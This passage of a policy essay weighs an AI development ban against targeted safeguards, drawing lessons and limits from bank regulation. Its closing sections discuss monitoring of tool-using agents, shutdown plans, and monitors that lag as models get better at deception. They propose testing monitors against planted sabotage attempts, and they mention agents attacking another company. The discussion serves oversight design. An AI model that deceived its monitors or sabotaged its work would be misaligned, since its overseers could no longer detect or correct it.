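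One objection to a ban is that it would sacrifice too many benefits. Altman and Brockman think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", for medicine, science and defence among other things. Supporters of a ban can reply that people would keep the AI they already have, and that forgoing some future benefits is a small loss if the alternative might be extinction.

In the earlier example, the chance of disaster is one in seven, and a targeted tool costs 1 and removes half the danger. Suppose a ban costs 10 and removes 90 percent. If the disaster costs 20, the tool has an average net benefit of 0.43, while the ban has an average net loss of 7.4. If the disaster costs 1,000, the average net benefit is 70 for the tool and 119 for the ban. The ban is better once the disaster costs more than about 158. But if half of the dangerous development continues despite the ban, the ban removes only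 45 percent of the danger, and the tool is better however much the disaster costs.

Compliance matters at least as much as the size of the disaster. The treaty's supporters have a good answer to Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, because they want the main rivals to stop together. Advanced chips also come from very few factories, which makes them easier to track than most dangerous goods. Research is harder to monitor because it may need only a few people and ordinary computers. The treaty proposal concedes that new methods of developing AI could weaken the treaty, but says it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today.

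Critics also fear what governments would do with the power to inspect data centres and forbid research. Mehta worries that officials could misuse even a reporting system, for example to spy on labs or punish those out of political favour, and suggests that the law should expire unless legislators renew it. A ban would need stronger powers, and it would be harder to limit with such a clause because the danger it was meant to prevent could return if it expired.

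A last objection is that scientists may never agree that superintelligence is safe, so a temporary ban could become permanent. Supporters of the ban would accept that result, and Altman and Brockman say they would too if the alternative were losing human control. Their limits and the proposed ban both make further progress depend on proof of safety. The two sides disagree about whether developers have already reached the point where they should stop, and whether the companies or governments should judge the proof.

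### Where the bank model breaks down

Mehta lists several reasons why bank rules may not work for AI. Auditors can check a bank's capital because its assets must equal its debts plus its capital. No similar equation applies to a model's autonomy or robustness, so a false score could survive an audit. Scores with decimal places could also make people feel safer than they are. Mehta proposes treating the scores as rough measurements and using exercises to test and correct them.

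Banks also have creditors who watch them to protect their own money. The cost of insuring Credit Suisse's debt rose sharply months before its collapse, which gave regulators a warning they did not have to produce themselves. No market prices the chance that an AI lab will cause a disaster. A lab's share price wouldn't reflect that chance either, because people other than its shareholders would suffer most of the harm.

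AI also gives regulators much less time to act. Regulators give banks up to a year's notice before raising a buffer, but Anthropic assessed three new models for biological risk between September and November 2026. A rule that changed that slowly would still be designed for older models when new ones arrived. INSEAD Knowledge notes that big banks must hold enough cash to survive for 30 days, which gives governments time to coordinate, but suggests that a serious AI crisis would require a response within one day. Mehta therefore lets a single dangerous test result tighten the safeguards immediately, without waiting for the slower index. This is sensible, but it reintroduces the errors that come from relying on a single test.

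Leakage may also do more harm in AI than in banking. In the British case, two thirds of the benefit of stricter bank rules survived the leak to foreign branches. With some AI dangers, one uncontrolled model may be enough to cause the whole disaster. OpenAI's *AI policy window* warns that models from around the world, including ones with published weights, will increasingly approach today's frontier. Mehta's proposal assumes that the major labs will comply and leaves rogue developers to other measures, such as export controls.

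Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says that even labs that want to slow down are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would be safer if all of them slowed, but each loses ground if it slows alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that they were asking for a way to slow down, not for a pause, because no means of coordinating the labs exists yet. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over the race with OpenAI, saying that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

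Governments may not stay committed either. Paech points out that by May 2026 EU lawmakers had agreed to postpone the AI Act's toughest rules on high-risk uses, some of them until 2028, while Washington was trying to override state laws. Then, within five weeks that summer, Washington twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Bank supervisors after 2008 at least shared the goal of financial stability. Paech thinks regulators of digital technology have no common goal, because they also disagree about privacy, competition and free expression.

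### Safeguards that need no timing

Some bank regulators avoid part of the timing problem with a neutral buffer. AI companies could likewise keep some safeguards in place at all times: protection against theft, monitoring of every agent that can use tools, incident reporting, and a rehearsed plan for shutting a model down. Paech contrasts the improvised response to Lehman Brothers in 2008 with the more orderly handling of Silicon Valley Bank, when officials had procedures ready.

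Standing safeguards avoid several problems with triggers. A company can't escape them by doing badly on a capability test, and it has no reason to rush a model out before the rules tighten. Nobody has to decide in the middle of a race that the danger has become serious enough. Standing safeguards also protect against dangers that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have warned of the Hugging Face break-in, even if nobody had predicted that agents would attack another company.

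These safeguards are a burden every year, even when nothing goes wrong. But monitoring and security slow a company down far less than a halt would, and both also help against ordinary thieves and faulty software. They are therefore easier to justify than a ban when the evidence is weak, and harder for a new government to attack as a response to an imaginary danger.

Standing safeguards don't solve the problem of rivals who refuse to adopt them, and they can become outdated. A bank's buffer is a percentage, so it grows automatically when the bank makes more loans, but a monitoring program doesn't automatically improve when the model it watches gets better at deception. A rule could deal with this by specifying the result instead of the method. For example, it could require a lab's monitors to catch a stated share of the sabotage attempts that outside testers create with the lab's newest model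 and secretly plant. The standard would then rise with the model's abilities, but a lab that could not meet it would have to stop using the model until it could. Even a standing safeguard may therefore need somebody outside the lab with the power to enforce a pause.
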